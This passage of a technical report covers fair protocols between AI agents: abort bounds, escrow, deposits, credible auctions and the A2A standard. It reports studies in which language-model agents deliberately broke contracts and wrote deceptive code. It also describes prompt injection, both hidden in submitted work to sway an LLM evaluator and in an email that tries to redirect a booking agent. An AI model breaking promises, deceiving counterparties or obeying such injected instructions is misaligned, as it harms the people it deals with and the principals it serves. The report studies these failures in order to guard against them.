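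Blum's coin toss has the same weakness. Alice knows her own number, so she knows who has won as soon as Bob guesses. If she has lost, she can blame a dropped connection. Suppose the software then starts a new toss, as software often does after a network error. Alice wins the first toss half the time, and when she doesn't, she wins the second half the time, so her chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If the rules allow k reruns, she loses only by losing all k + 1 tosses, and her chance of winning is:

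1 − 2^−(k+1)

Alice wins 94% of the time with three reruns and 99.9% with nine. Bob could refuse reruns and toss his own coin whenever Alice leaves, but that also gives her a second chance, so she still wins 75% of the time.

### More rounds reduce the advantage

Alice's advantage is large because she learns the whole result from a single message, Bob's guess, while Bob still knows nothing. A longer protocol could reveal the result gradually, so that a party who left early would be only slightly ahead. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that this can reduce the advantage but never remove it.

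In Cleve's model, two parties exchange messages for r rounds, and each ends with a bit, 0 or 1. If one party stops, the other must still produce a bit. The bias of a bit x is |Pr[x = 0] − 1/2|, the distance between its probability of being 0 and one half. Suppose two honest parties end with the same bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε, where ε is above zero. Then at least one of the parties has a way to cheat that gives the other's bit a bias of at least:

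ε / (4r + 1)

If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the minimum bias is 1/(8r + 2). With 10 rounds, that is about 1.2 percentage points, and getting it below 0.1 percentage points takes at least 125 rounds.

The theorem assumes the two parties have no trusted third party. It also applies to larger groups if half or more of the members cheat together. If fewer than half cheat, protocols with negligible bias exist. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the cheating party doesn't break the cryptography. It follows the rules exactly until it leaves, and needs little more computing power than an honest party.

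The requirement that the remaining party still produce a bit is essential. Moran, Naor and Segev note in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that Blum's toss meets only a weaker standard, "security with abort", which lets the remaining party stop without a result. That standard is enough if the agents can drop the matter, but not if they must reach a decision by a deadline.

Cleve's proof is based on the bit that each party would produce if the other left at a given point, which Cleve calls the party's default. Before any messages, the two defaults are independent, so they match about half the time. If one party's default is lopsided at the start, the other can exploit that by leaving immediately. By the end, the defaults match with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so some of the messages must make a match more likely.

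Before sending such a message, A works out its own default. If that is the bit A wants, A sends the message and then leaves, since B's default is now more likely to match. Otherwise, A leaves without sending it, and B falls back on an earlier default that is less likely to match A's unwanted bit. Cleve lists 4r + 1 cheats, covering every round, both parties and both bits, plus one that leaves at the start. Their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them has a bias that large. Even a cheat that can leave only at one round fixed in advance can achieve half that bias, according to *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021).

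Cleve also described a protocol that limits how much a party can gain by leaving. The parties toss r coins and go with the majority, and if one party refuses to open a toss, the other fills in random bits for that toss and the rest. With 101 tosses, a single toss decides the majority only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. A cheat who refuses to open a lost toss gets it redrawn, which changes it half the time, so the cheat wins about 54% of the time instead of 50%. This advantage is proportional to 1/√r, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tosses.

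More than twenty years later, Moran and colleagues got close to Cleve's limit, with a bias of at most 1/(4r − c) for some constant c. Their protocol hides the round in which the real result appears. Before that round, a party learns nothing about the result, and leaving afterwards is useless because the other party has the result too. A cheat therefore has to guess the round. The protocol needs a more powerful cryptographic tool than commitments, and Moran and colleagues left a practical version for future work. They also point out that protocols using commitments only as sealed envelopes can't get the bias below about 1/√r.

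The results are weaker with more parties. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021) reports that three-party protocols had nearly reached Cleve's limit, but that the best known bias for large groups of n parties was still about n/√r.

### Swapping goods takes a third party

When agents trade digital goods, such as a dataset for digital cash, whoever sends first may get nothing back. An exchange is fair if an honest party never ends up giving its item without receiving the other's.

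*Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, recounts a 1980 proof by Even and Yacobi that two parties who distrust each other can't exchange items fairly on their own. Suppose they could. In some round, A first receives enough information to have B's item. B takes part in that round only if it already has enough information to have A's item, which it must have received in an earlier round. But then B could have stopped after that earlier round with both items, so the protocol wasn't fair. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that the parties need somebody they all trust in advance even on a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time.

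The third party can handle every exchange by collecting both items, checking them against their descriptions and passing them on. In an "optimistic" protocol, it steps in only when something goes wrong. This works if it can supply the missing item or take back the delivered one. Pagnia and colleagues advise the owner of a revocable item to send it first. A buyer could therefore pay first, by a method the third party can reverse, and get the money back if the dataset never arrives.

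Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, optimistic and timely protocol for signing contracts, a signer that waits for the other instead of calling the third party gives the other an advantage. For a while, the other signer can decide whether the contract takes effect. A supplier holding a buyer's half-completed order could use that time to look for a better price.

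### What each remedy relies on

Designers who can't prevent a party from leaving can make it unprofitable or harmless, but every remedy requires the parties to trust something else.

| Remedy | What happens if a party leaves | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Count leaving as a loss | The other party wins | Whoever decides which of them left |
| Deposit | The party that left forfeits money | Whoever holds the money and keeps the clock |
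| Timed commitment | The other party works out the hidden choice by computer | An estimate of the fastest computer anyone has |
| Gradual release | Both parties can finish by computer | That their computers are about equally fast |
| Escrow | The third party keeps or returns the items | The third party's honesty and availability |

**Counting an abort as a loss** suits the laptop auction. The seller treats an unopened offer as no offer and never reruns the auction, so an agent that offered less than the pallet is worth to its retailer has no reason to keep a winning offer sealed.

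An agent can get round this rule by committing to several offers under different names. Suppose B commits to $3,000 and $5,000, and A then opens an offer of $2,500. B opens only the $3,000 offer and saves $2,000. The seller has to check who is behind each commitment, or make it expensive to leave one unopened.

The rule also fails if nobody knows which result counts as a loss. Suppose a coin toss decides between file formats X and Y, and the agents use X if somebody leaves. An agent that secretly prefers X can leave whenever the toss favours Y, so it always gets X.

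**A deposit** deters an abort if it is at least as large as the loss the party would escape. Suppose a party has lost S dollars and leaving would cancel the loss. It ends up with −S if it stays and −D if it leaves, where D is its deposit. Leaving is better only if −D is greater than −S, so the deposit deters it when:

D ≥ S

A party whose deposit is exactly S is indifferent between staying and leaving, so a designer should ask for slightly more. If leaving leads to a rerun, S is the difference between what the party expects from the rerun and what it gets by staying. In an even bet of $100, staying costs the loser $100 and a fair rerun is worth $0 on average, so the deposit must again be at least $100. If the party forfeits its deposit only with probability q, the condition becomes D ≥ S/q. When q is 1/2, the $100 bet needs a deposit of at least $200.

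In the auction, B's deposit on the $5,000 commitment would have to be at least $2,000. The seller doesn't know this figure in advance, but no agent should offer more than $5,000, so a flat deposit of $5,000 per commitment covers any saving. A deposit proportional to the offer would tie up less money but reveal the offer.

**A timed commitment** hides the choice in a puzzle that anyone can solve with enough calculation. The puzzle can be a long chain of squarings in which each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't make it faster to solve. Alice must prove at the start that the puzzle contains a valid choice. If she later refuses to open her commitment, Bob solves the puzzle, so her refusal only delays him.

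If the fastest machine would need an hour, Bob must guess well before the hour is up, or he could solve the puzzle first. His own computer might need ten hours, which is too long for many deals. A party with a faster chip than the designer allowed for could read the choice early. Cleve's limit doesn't apply here because it assumes a model with no clock, where a party can take as long as it needs before replying.

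**Gradual release** suits an exchange of secrets. Suppose agents A and B each encrypt their item with a 128-bit key, swap the encrypted items, and then take turns revealing their keys one bit at a time. If B leaves with 40 bits of A's key still missing, A is missing at most 41 bits of B's. A computer that tries a billion keys per second needs at most 18 minutes to find 40 bits and 37 minutes to find 41. But if A's computer is a thousand times slower, A may need 25 days. Each agent also needs proof that the bits it receives are genuine.

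### When an honest agent crashes

An agent that has stopped replying may not be cheating. Pagnia and colleagues point out that if a network can delay messages indefinitely, a waiting party can't tell whether its counterpart is slow or has left. Language-model agents may also go silent for other reasons, such as reaching a usage limit or waiting for their principal's approval.

Penalties for leaving also fall on agents that crash. If an agent crashes in one auction out of a thousand, a $5,000 deposit costs its principal $5 per auction on average. Penalties also give a rival a reason to make an agent fail. If A receives B's deposit whenever B misses the deadline, A gains by flooding B's server with traffic until the deadline has passed.

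A generous deadline for opening commitments reduces honest failures, and the only drawback is delay, since all the choices are already fixed. It also helps to leave the model out of this step. The tool that stores the agent's choice and random number can send the opening as soon as both commitments arrive, with a backup on another machine, so the agent can't forget to open its commitment or decide not to.

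A platform operator can look for selective aborts in its records. An honest agent should go silent about as often when it opens first, before it knows the result, as when it opens second. An agent that goes silent almost only when it opens second is probably leaving on purpose.

### Missing and misplaced timeouts

The blockchain game of rock-paper-scissors had one timeout that could be triggered too early and lacked another altogether. CodeHawks' *Invalid TimeoutReveal When Only One Commit Exists* describes a function that should cancel a game if a player fails to reveal its move by a deadline. The contract didn't set that deadline until both players had committed, and it treated the missing value as a time in the past. A player that had committed could therefore cancel the game before its opponent did and recover its stake, perhaps because it didn't want to play that opponent. The judge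 accepted the report and rated it high severity.

The reviewer proposed allowing cancellation only after both players have committed and the deadline has passed, but that could leave a player unable to recover its stake. CodeHawks' *Missing Commit Phase Timeout Mechanism Allows Game Blocking* describes a player that joins a game and can't get its stake back if its opponent stops responding. The judge also accepted this finding, with medium severity. In the first reviewer's test, one player committed and waited a week for an opponent that never committed, and the faulty timeout returned the waiting player's stake. Under the proposed fix, that player would have kept waiting. The contract also needs a separate deadline for committing, after which a player that has committed can leave with its stake.

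A designer can catch both mistakes by adding a column to the audit table that records, for each message, what happens if it never arrives and who gains.

### Agents that release the money

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed escrow standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. A client locks its payment in a contract, and the provider it hires does the work and submits a reference to the finished work. An evaluator, which can be an agent, a program or the client itself, then either approves the work, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, reports that the proposal was a response to more than $3 million in agent-to-agent transactions made without escrow, though that figure is unaudited.

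The draft protects the provider from a client that changes its mind, but it creates new ways for a party to leave early. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the job's expiry time, anybody can trigger a refund to the client, even if the provider has submitted the work. A client that already has the work therefore gains if the evaluator does nothing, and a bribe to do nothing is hard to prove because the result looks like a crash. Unibase's *ERC-8183 Settlement* describes an implementation that adds a grace period before the client can recover the payment for submitted work. This gives a slow evaluator time to finish, but a bribed one can wait until the grace period ends.

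The draft's reference code also has a race condition. After the expiry time, the evaluator can still approve the work as long as nobody has claimed the refund, so who gets the money depends on whether the blockchain processes the approval or the refund first. A client that sees a pending approval can try to get its refund processed before the approval. To prevent this, the code should allow refunds for submitted work only once approvals are no longer possible.

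Another order flaw in the reference code could let a provider that sees a client's payment waiting raise the price first, up to the amount the client has authorised the contract to take. The draft prevents this by requiring the client to state the price it expects when it pays, but the reference code omits this check.

The client can also attach a "hook", an extra program that runs at each step and can block it. Hooks can block approvals but not refunds after expiry. Crapis and colleagues advise clients to check their hooks carefully, but the provider is at greater risk, because a client could choose a hook that blocks approval until the job expires and then take its money back. The reference code accepts only hooks that an administrator has approved, so the provider has to trust the administrator.

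Even if the timing is right, the outcome still depends on the evaluator. Pagnia and colleagues argue that a trusted third party must follow a procedure known to both sides and must be available when they need it. The draft guarantees neither. It warns that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, but provides no appeal.

Mao and colleagues describe several ways an attacker could exploit this. A provider could bribe the evaluator, or one party could secretly run both. An attacker could also register many false identities to improve its chances of being selected, or see an evaluator's assignment waiting in the queue and get its own evaluator assigned first. Mao and colleagues consider collusion over escrow one of the more speculative of their 12 types of attack, because few published works demonstrate it directly.

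A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum explained that a provider that controls the evaluator through a second blockchain address can submit worthless work, approve it and collect the payment. This fraud would be hard to detect because the record looks like that of any completed job, and the contract can check that the two addresses differ but not that they belong to different people. Conversely, a client that acts as its own evaluator can reject good work and refund itself.

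Another contributor proposed drawing evaluators at random from a pool whose members have put down deposits. In their test system, members with larger deposits are more likely to be selected, and new members wait 24 hours before they can receive jobs. Random selection stops the client from choosing its own evaluator, but a provider that secretly supplies 10% of the pool's deposits will evaluate roughly 10% of its own jobs.

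The deposit rule applies to evaluators too, except that S is now the total payment an evaluator could misdirect at one time. An evaluator with 20 open jobs worth $500 each could misdirect $10,000. If somebody detects such fraud half the time, the deposit must be at least $20,000. Somebody also has to decide whether the evaluator cheated before taking its deposit, and that judge could accept bribes as well.

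A provider could manipulate an evaluator that runs on a language model without bribing it, by hiding instructions to the model in the work it submits. Using several models makes this harder, but it can also let a single doubtful model block the provider's payment. In a test that a participant described in the *ERC-8183* thread, an evaluator consulted three models. Two approved the work and one found too little evidence, which gave a score of 0.667. That was below the evaluator's threshold, so it rejected the work.

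The draft also allows the evaluator to be a program that checks a mathematical proof. Nobody can bribe or persuade such a program, although both sides must still trust its code. It suits jobs such as a calculation with a checkable answer, but not a logo or a market report, whose quality somebody has to judge.

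## Making promises and operators accountable

A commitment scheme stops a sender from changing its message, but doesn't control what the sender does afterwards. The winner of the laptop auction can open a sealed offer of $5,000, pass every check and then fail to pay. The seller can take the money and send fewer laptops than it promised. Agents that promise to do something later need some other way to bind themselves.

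Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that courts and other outside enforcers can do little to enforce a promise unless it is "ex post verifiable", meaning that people can check afterwards, from what the parties did, whether they kept it. "I will pay $5,000 by Friday" is verifiable in this sense, but "I will consider your offer fairly" isn't.

The table compares five ways to bind an agent's conduct.

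| Method | What it enforces | Who enforces it | What others can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with payments | A price for each breach it lists | Whoever can move the parties' money | Bad terms, and conduct the contract doesn't mention |
| Mediator | The moves it makes for parties that delegate to it | The mediator | A mediator that departs from its announced plan |
| Reputation | Nothing directly, but a cheat may get worse deals later | Future partners | A final deal, a new name, or a record that partners misread |
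| Published source code | The moves the program makes | Whoever runs the programs | Misleading code, or code that reveals a choice too early |
| Machine-checked proofs | Formal clauses, checked before each action | Software that both sides have inspected | Clauses that don't say what the parties meant |

### Contracts that nobody enforces

An agent may also keep a contract because the other party will stop cooperating if it doesn't. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. One agent played a caterer and the other a customer, with payment and delivery in alternating weeks. Both saw every payment and delivery, but only the caterer knew its stock and ingredient costs.

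The researchers wrote 180 contracts and had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry them out in both roles. They told each model to maximise its own gain. The models' opponents were programs, including one that kept to the contract until the model broke it and another that never paid or delivered anything.

The models often broke their contracts with the cooperative program. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of its games as customer, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the food. It was about $22 better off per game than a customer program that kept its contracts. The table shows the results for caterers.

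| Caterer | Broke the contract first | Profit with a cooperative customer | Loss to a customer that never paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.90 | $19.60 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.70 | $11.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.70 | $0 |
| Program that kept its word | 2.8% | $49.00 | $0 |

Even the program sometimes failed to deliver, because prices and supplies were partly random. But the models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet, so hard contracts don't explain their behaviour. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of caterers' breaches were deliberate.

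The models were much better at protecting themselves. When the other side broke the contract first, they broke it in return in 89.5% to 100% of games. This is good evidence that agents can limit a loss once they see a breach, although Claude and Gemini kept spending money on customers that had paid nothing.

These breaches were unusually easy to spot. A customer would find it harder to judge a caterer that delivered half an order and blamed spoilage, because it couldn't see the caterer's stock. Spotting a breach also helps only if the victim can still withhold something. The schedule began and ended with a payment week, so the customer always had the last move. A caterer that didn't receive the final payment could see the breach but had already delivered everything. Moving the final payment before the last delivery would give the caterer the last move instead. Escrow could protect both sides.

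Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same party again, cut breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. It also cut their earnings, and caterers earned much less than the program that kept its word. A principal therefore has a reason to leave out such an instruction, and the other party can't see whether the model was given one.

Pairs of models reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts failed to benefit both sides. Unless the researchers prompted them, the models did not add clauses saying what should happen if a delivery fell short.

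### Comparing payments, mediators and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to make cooperation worthwhile. One of its games was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player that defects alone gets 3, and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

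A contract can reverse this. Suppose a lone defector must pay the other player t points:

- Against a player that cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − t.
- Against a player that defects, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1.

Cooperating is better in both cases if t is more than 1. The players need somebody who can collect the payment, but they don't need to trust each other.

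A mediator can get the same result without payments. It announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate their move to it, and defect for a player that delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the other player doesn't, both choices earn the same. So a player that would otherwise defect loses nothing by delegating.

Repeated play and reputation discourage defection because a player that defects now may face defection later. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all these arrangements can sustain cooperation among rational players, as long as further rounds are likely enough in the arrangements that depend on them. But universal defection also remains stable, so the proof doesn't establish which outcome the players will reach.

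To find out, the researchers had six models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games in every combination, making more than 50,000 decisions. With contracts and mediators, the agents themselves proposed the terms and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the models that earned more became more common.

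| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

An agent can still get the worse side of a reliably enforced contract, though the average scores don't show this. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers describe as sometimes "overly nice", scored 0.557.

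GPT-4o did badly for another reason. It sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best move, but still chose at random in order to stay unpredictable.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that reputation may have worked poorly because agents have to work out what a record predicts, whereas contracts spell out the new incentives. Adding the records of past partners made the results worse. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. If agents in a market did the same, a cheat could gain by starting again under a new name. However, partners lacked a record only at the start of the experiment, so the models may simply have been more cooperative in early rounds.

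The ranking applies to the versions the researchers built, and a simpler rating system might do better. They have not yet established whether stronger agents could use these arrangements to exploit weaker ones or to collude against outsiders.

### Contracts in code and in prose

The form of a contract can matter as much as its terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tests this with CT-Bench, a game in which two agents cross a board of red and blue squares. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour, but one agent starts with red chips and the other with blue. An agent scores 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left.

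An agent could promise to pay for some of the other agent's later moves, then break the promise. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without contracts, the models failed to honour 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. These failures include cases where an agent had run out of chips.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a model turned the agreement into a short list of squares and the agent who would supply the chips for each. Both agents had to approve the list, and software then transferred the chips automatically. In another version, the contract was the text of the negotiation, and a judge model reread it before each move to decide whether it applied.

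On 20 of the boards, each agent needed two chips from the other. Both agents reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract in code and 46% with one in prose. Prose contracts covered about as many squares as coded ones, and both kinds usually left some trading to do. But agents with prose contracts proposed only 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 for agents with coded contracts. They also cited their contract as the reason for 94% of their refusals, compared with 74% for agents with coded contracts. Agents with prose contracts seem to have assumed that the contract gave them more than it did.

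On boards where only one agent needed help, a coded contract raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger one's. But when the agents could trade points instead of chips, only one agent stood to receive any points in 39% of the contracts. The researchers used older models. They also ran most boards only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

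Enforcement can also hurt an agent that misjudges what it will want later. *FRP-38*, an early project on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, let GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 bind themselves with contracts in several games. Cooperation rose markedly in the simpler games, but results varied in the more complex ones. In a game about harvesting apples, GPT-4 sometimes proposed or accepted limits on picking nearby apples when many were close by, then picked them anyway and paid the penalty. The other two models more often declined such contracts.

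### Programs that can read each other

An agent can make a promise more believable by handing over the program that will make its moves. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a program could cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2 points. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1 point, so neither gains by switching. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

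The exact-copy rule is fragile because one extra space in the code would end cooperation. A more flexible program has to work out what unfamiliar code will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models could do this by asking them to predict whether each of 239 published strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated.

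The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time without the strategies' names and comments, and 84% when the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Always giving the more common answer would have scored at least 50%. Newer models may do better, but anyone who relies on published code needs to allow for such mistakes.

The researchers also had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs for two games and rewrite them nine times, seeing the opponent's latest version before each rewrite. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Only the last group often wrote feints, code that appeared mainly intended to mislead the reader. These agents took some points from the cooperative ones but didn't do much better than their opponents overall.

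Readable code did not guarantee cooperation. In a simulation of long-run competition in the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could become dominant, depending on the starting mix of agents. In the other game, which involved collecting coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their score prevailed.

Publishing code can also create an order flaw. In matching pennies, a program that always picks heads reveals its choice to anyone who reads it, although a program that draws a random number during play does not. A bidding program could reveal both its formula and what the laptops are worth to its retailer. An agent that reads its rival's program before writing its own also gains a last-mover advantage. To prevent this, both agents can exchange hashes of their programs before revealing them, and whoever runs the programs can check that they match the hashes.

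### A proof before every action

Reading an agent's code is impractical if the agent is a large language model. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, instead propose checking each action. The parties write their agreement as precise clauses, and the agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its access to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action can't break a clause. The Airlock performs the action only after verifying the proof.

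In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent can commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by a model both sides chose. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee. It pays the fee when the agent proves the bookings and visa are complete, and refunds the family if the visa is refused or 30 days pass.

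Suppose the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, and still can't prove it. It then receives an email with hidden instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. Neither the Airlock nor the agent has to recognise the conflict of interest or the attack.

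Finding a proof can be hard but checking one is easy, so the agent does the finding. Many proofs are simple. For example, to book a €900 room with nothing yet spent, the agent needs to show that the hotel's recorded rating is at least 7 and that the total, including fees, stays within €2,000. Ciliberto and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the clauses hold whatever the agent does, assuming that the Airlock works properly and its descriptions of the outside services are accurate. The parties can use attestation to check which software is running, but not whether a hotel will honour a booking.

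The guarantee covers the clauses as written, which may not match what the parties meant. If a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require matching dates, the agent can meet every clause and deliver a useless trip. It could also choose a partner hotel rated 7 over a better one at the same price. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model.

Several other risks remain:

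- An agent that can't find a proof in time can't act, so the family may get its refund but no holiday.
- If the agent runs on an outside company's model, that company sees whatever the agent reads.
- Two parties could use a binding contract to harm somebody else, for example by making a threat more credible.

Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs they need, or what resources this takes. Their design covers only one agent under one contract, so it would need further work to run an auction between rivals.

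### An auctioneer's invented bid

Sealed bids protect bidders from each other, but they can make it easier for the auctioneer to cheat. Suppose one bidder offers $5 and another offers $10 in a second-price auction. An honest auctioneer charges the winner the second-highest bid, $5, but a dishonest one can charge $9 and claim someone else bid $9. The winner can't see the other bids, and the loser learns only that it lost.

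Economists call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by cheating in ways that no single bidder could detect. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, describe a result by Akbarpour and Li about auctions of a single item that earn the seller as much as possible. No such auction can be credible, finish in one round and make it best for bidders to bid their true value. It can have any two of these properties:

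| Auction | True value is the best bid | One round | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ascending | Yes | No | Yes |

All three auctions have a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid, so inventing a lower bid doesn't change the price. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer can pretend that a rival is still bidding, but it doesn't know at what price the real bidder will leave. If it pushes the price past that point, it loses the sale. Inventing a rival therefore works like raising the reserve price, which can't increase average revenue if the reserve is already set to maximize it.

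An ascending auction can be too slow for some markets, such as online advertising, where auctions have to finish in milliseconds, before a page loads. Ferreira and Weinberg report that major advertising exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions because customers wanted more transparency. That made the auctions credible, but bidders had to work out how far below their true value to bid.

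### Fines for unopened bids

Commitments make it possible to combine credibility, truthful bidding and speed, using two rounds instead of one. Ferreira and Weinberg's auction works like this:

1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to its bid.
2. The auctioneer forwards all the commitments to all the bidders.
3. The bidders open their commitments, and the auctioneer forwards the openings.
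4. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest opened bid, or the reserve price if that is higher.

These rules apply when every bidder's value comes from the same distribution. The auctioneer can still invent bidders, but it must fix their bids before it sees any real ones. The remaining problem is that it can leave an invented bid unopened, much as a bidder in the laptop auction could commit to several offers and open only the one that suited it.

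Suppose there is one real buyer, who values the item at $1 or $2 with equal probability, and the reserve price is $1. An honest seller always gets $1. A dishonest seller commits to a fake bid of $2 and waits for the buyer to open its bid. If the buyer bid $2, the seller opens the fake bid, the tie goes to the buyer, and the seller collects $2. If the buyer bid $1, the seller leaves the fake bid closed and collects $1. The dishonest seller's average revenue is therefore $1.50.

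Ferreira and Weinberg's remedy is to fine anyone who leaves a bid unopened and pay the fine to the winner. With a fine of $1, the seller's choices look like this:

| | Buyer bids $1 | Buyer bids $2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest seller | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Fake bid of $2, no fine | $1 | $2 | $1.50 |
| Fake bid of $2, fine of $1 | $0 | $2 | $1 |

If the buyer bids $1, the seller can either leave the fake bid closed, collect $1 and pay it back as the fine, or open the fake bid and lose the sale. It gets nothing either way, so the seller no longer profits from cheating. With a smaller fine of f dollars, the dishonest seller's average is (3 − f)/2, which is still above $1.

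The necessary fine depends on how much buyers might be willing to pay. If that amount has a known maximum, a fine just above it always works. A smaller fine is enough when very high values are rare in a precise sense, as they are in the laptop example. Values there are spread evenly up to $10,000, so the seller's best reserve price is $5,000. A fine of $5,000 for each unopened bid would remove the seller's reason to invent bids in a second-price auction.

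No fine is large enough to deter fake bids if extremely high values are too common. Suppose the chance that a buyer values the item at x dollars or more is 1/x, for every x above 1. An honest seller earns $1 on average at any reserve price, because a price ten times higher sells a tenth as often. But a dishonest seller can commit to ten fake bids, each 100 times the one before, and open only those the buyer can beat. It collects almost $1 on average from each fake bid, for a total of at least $9.80. If the lowest fake bid is high enough, fines are so rare that they hardly matter.

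Someone also has to collect the fine. An invented bidder won't pay it, so each bidder needs to leave a deposit with someone other than the seller before the auction.

The seller might also show different bidders different lists of commitments. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later work by Chitra and colleagues in which the auction runs over a public broadcast channel, where everyone sees the same messages. It also reports that Ganesh and Zhang extended the design to some sales of more than one item.

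The definition of credibility considers only cheating that no bidder can detect, so it doesn't cover a seller that shows one agent's offer to a rival. The rival would know that the seller had broken the rules, but would have no reason to complain. The laptop seller could therefore run a first-price auction, which counts as credible, and still leak the faster agent's offer. If both agents send commitments, the seller can't read or leak either offer until both offers are fixed.

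## Running the protocol between deployed agents

Commitments, deposits and fines all depend on software that gets the right message to the right party at the right time. Few companies will write that software from scratch, and many will build on the Agent2Agent (A2A) message standard. A2A had more than 150 supporting organisations by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Version 1.0.0 of the standard still appears to be current, since MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list it for a product update of 2 November 2026.

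### What A2A provides

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent that offers a service publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, address, skills and login requirements. A client agent reads the card, logs in and sends a message. The other agent replies with a message or opens a task, a piece of work with an ID that the client can use to look up its state. A task may be in progress or waiting for input, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, after which it accepts no more messages. Related tasks can share a context, an identifier that groups them into one conversation.

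The laptop seller could use all of this to receive and track offers. But as Albayaydh and Zhao point out, A2A has no rules to make a negotiation fair or hard to manipulate. The table compares what a sealed auction needs with what A2A provides.

| The auction needs | A2A provides | The designer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A login, and an Agent Card that its publisher can sign | A list of approved companies and their keys |
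| Capabilities | Each agent's own description of its skills | Evidence that the description is true |
| Fair order | Task states, with the time of the latest change | A closing time, and a ban on opening offers before it |
| Secret offers | Encrypted connections, and limits on who can look up a task | A way to hide offers from the seller as well |
| Binding terms | Nothing | Signed rules and deposits |
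| Payment | Nothing, as separate standards cover it | Escrow |

People may expect too much of the signature on an Agent Card, since a fraudster can sign their own card. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the signature protects the card against tampering but leaves the client to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

A2A allows an agent to deliver the same notification twice, so a program that pays on every notification could pay twice. A client can also ask to cancel a task, but the request may fail, so an agent can't count on being able to withdraw an offer.

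### Loopholes for agents that obey every rule

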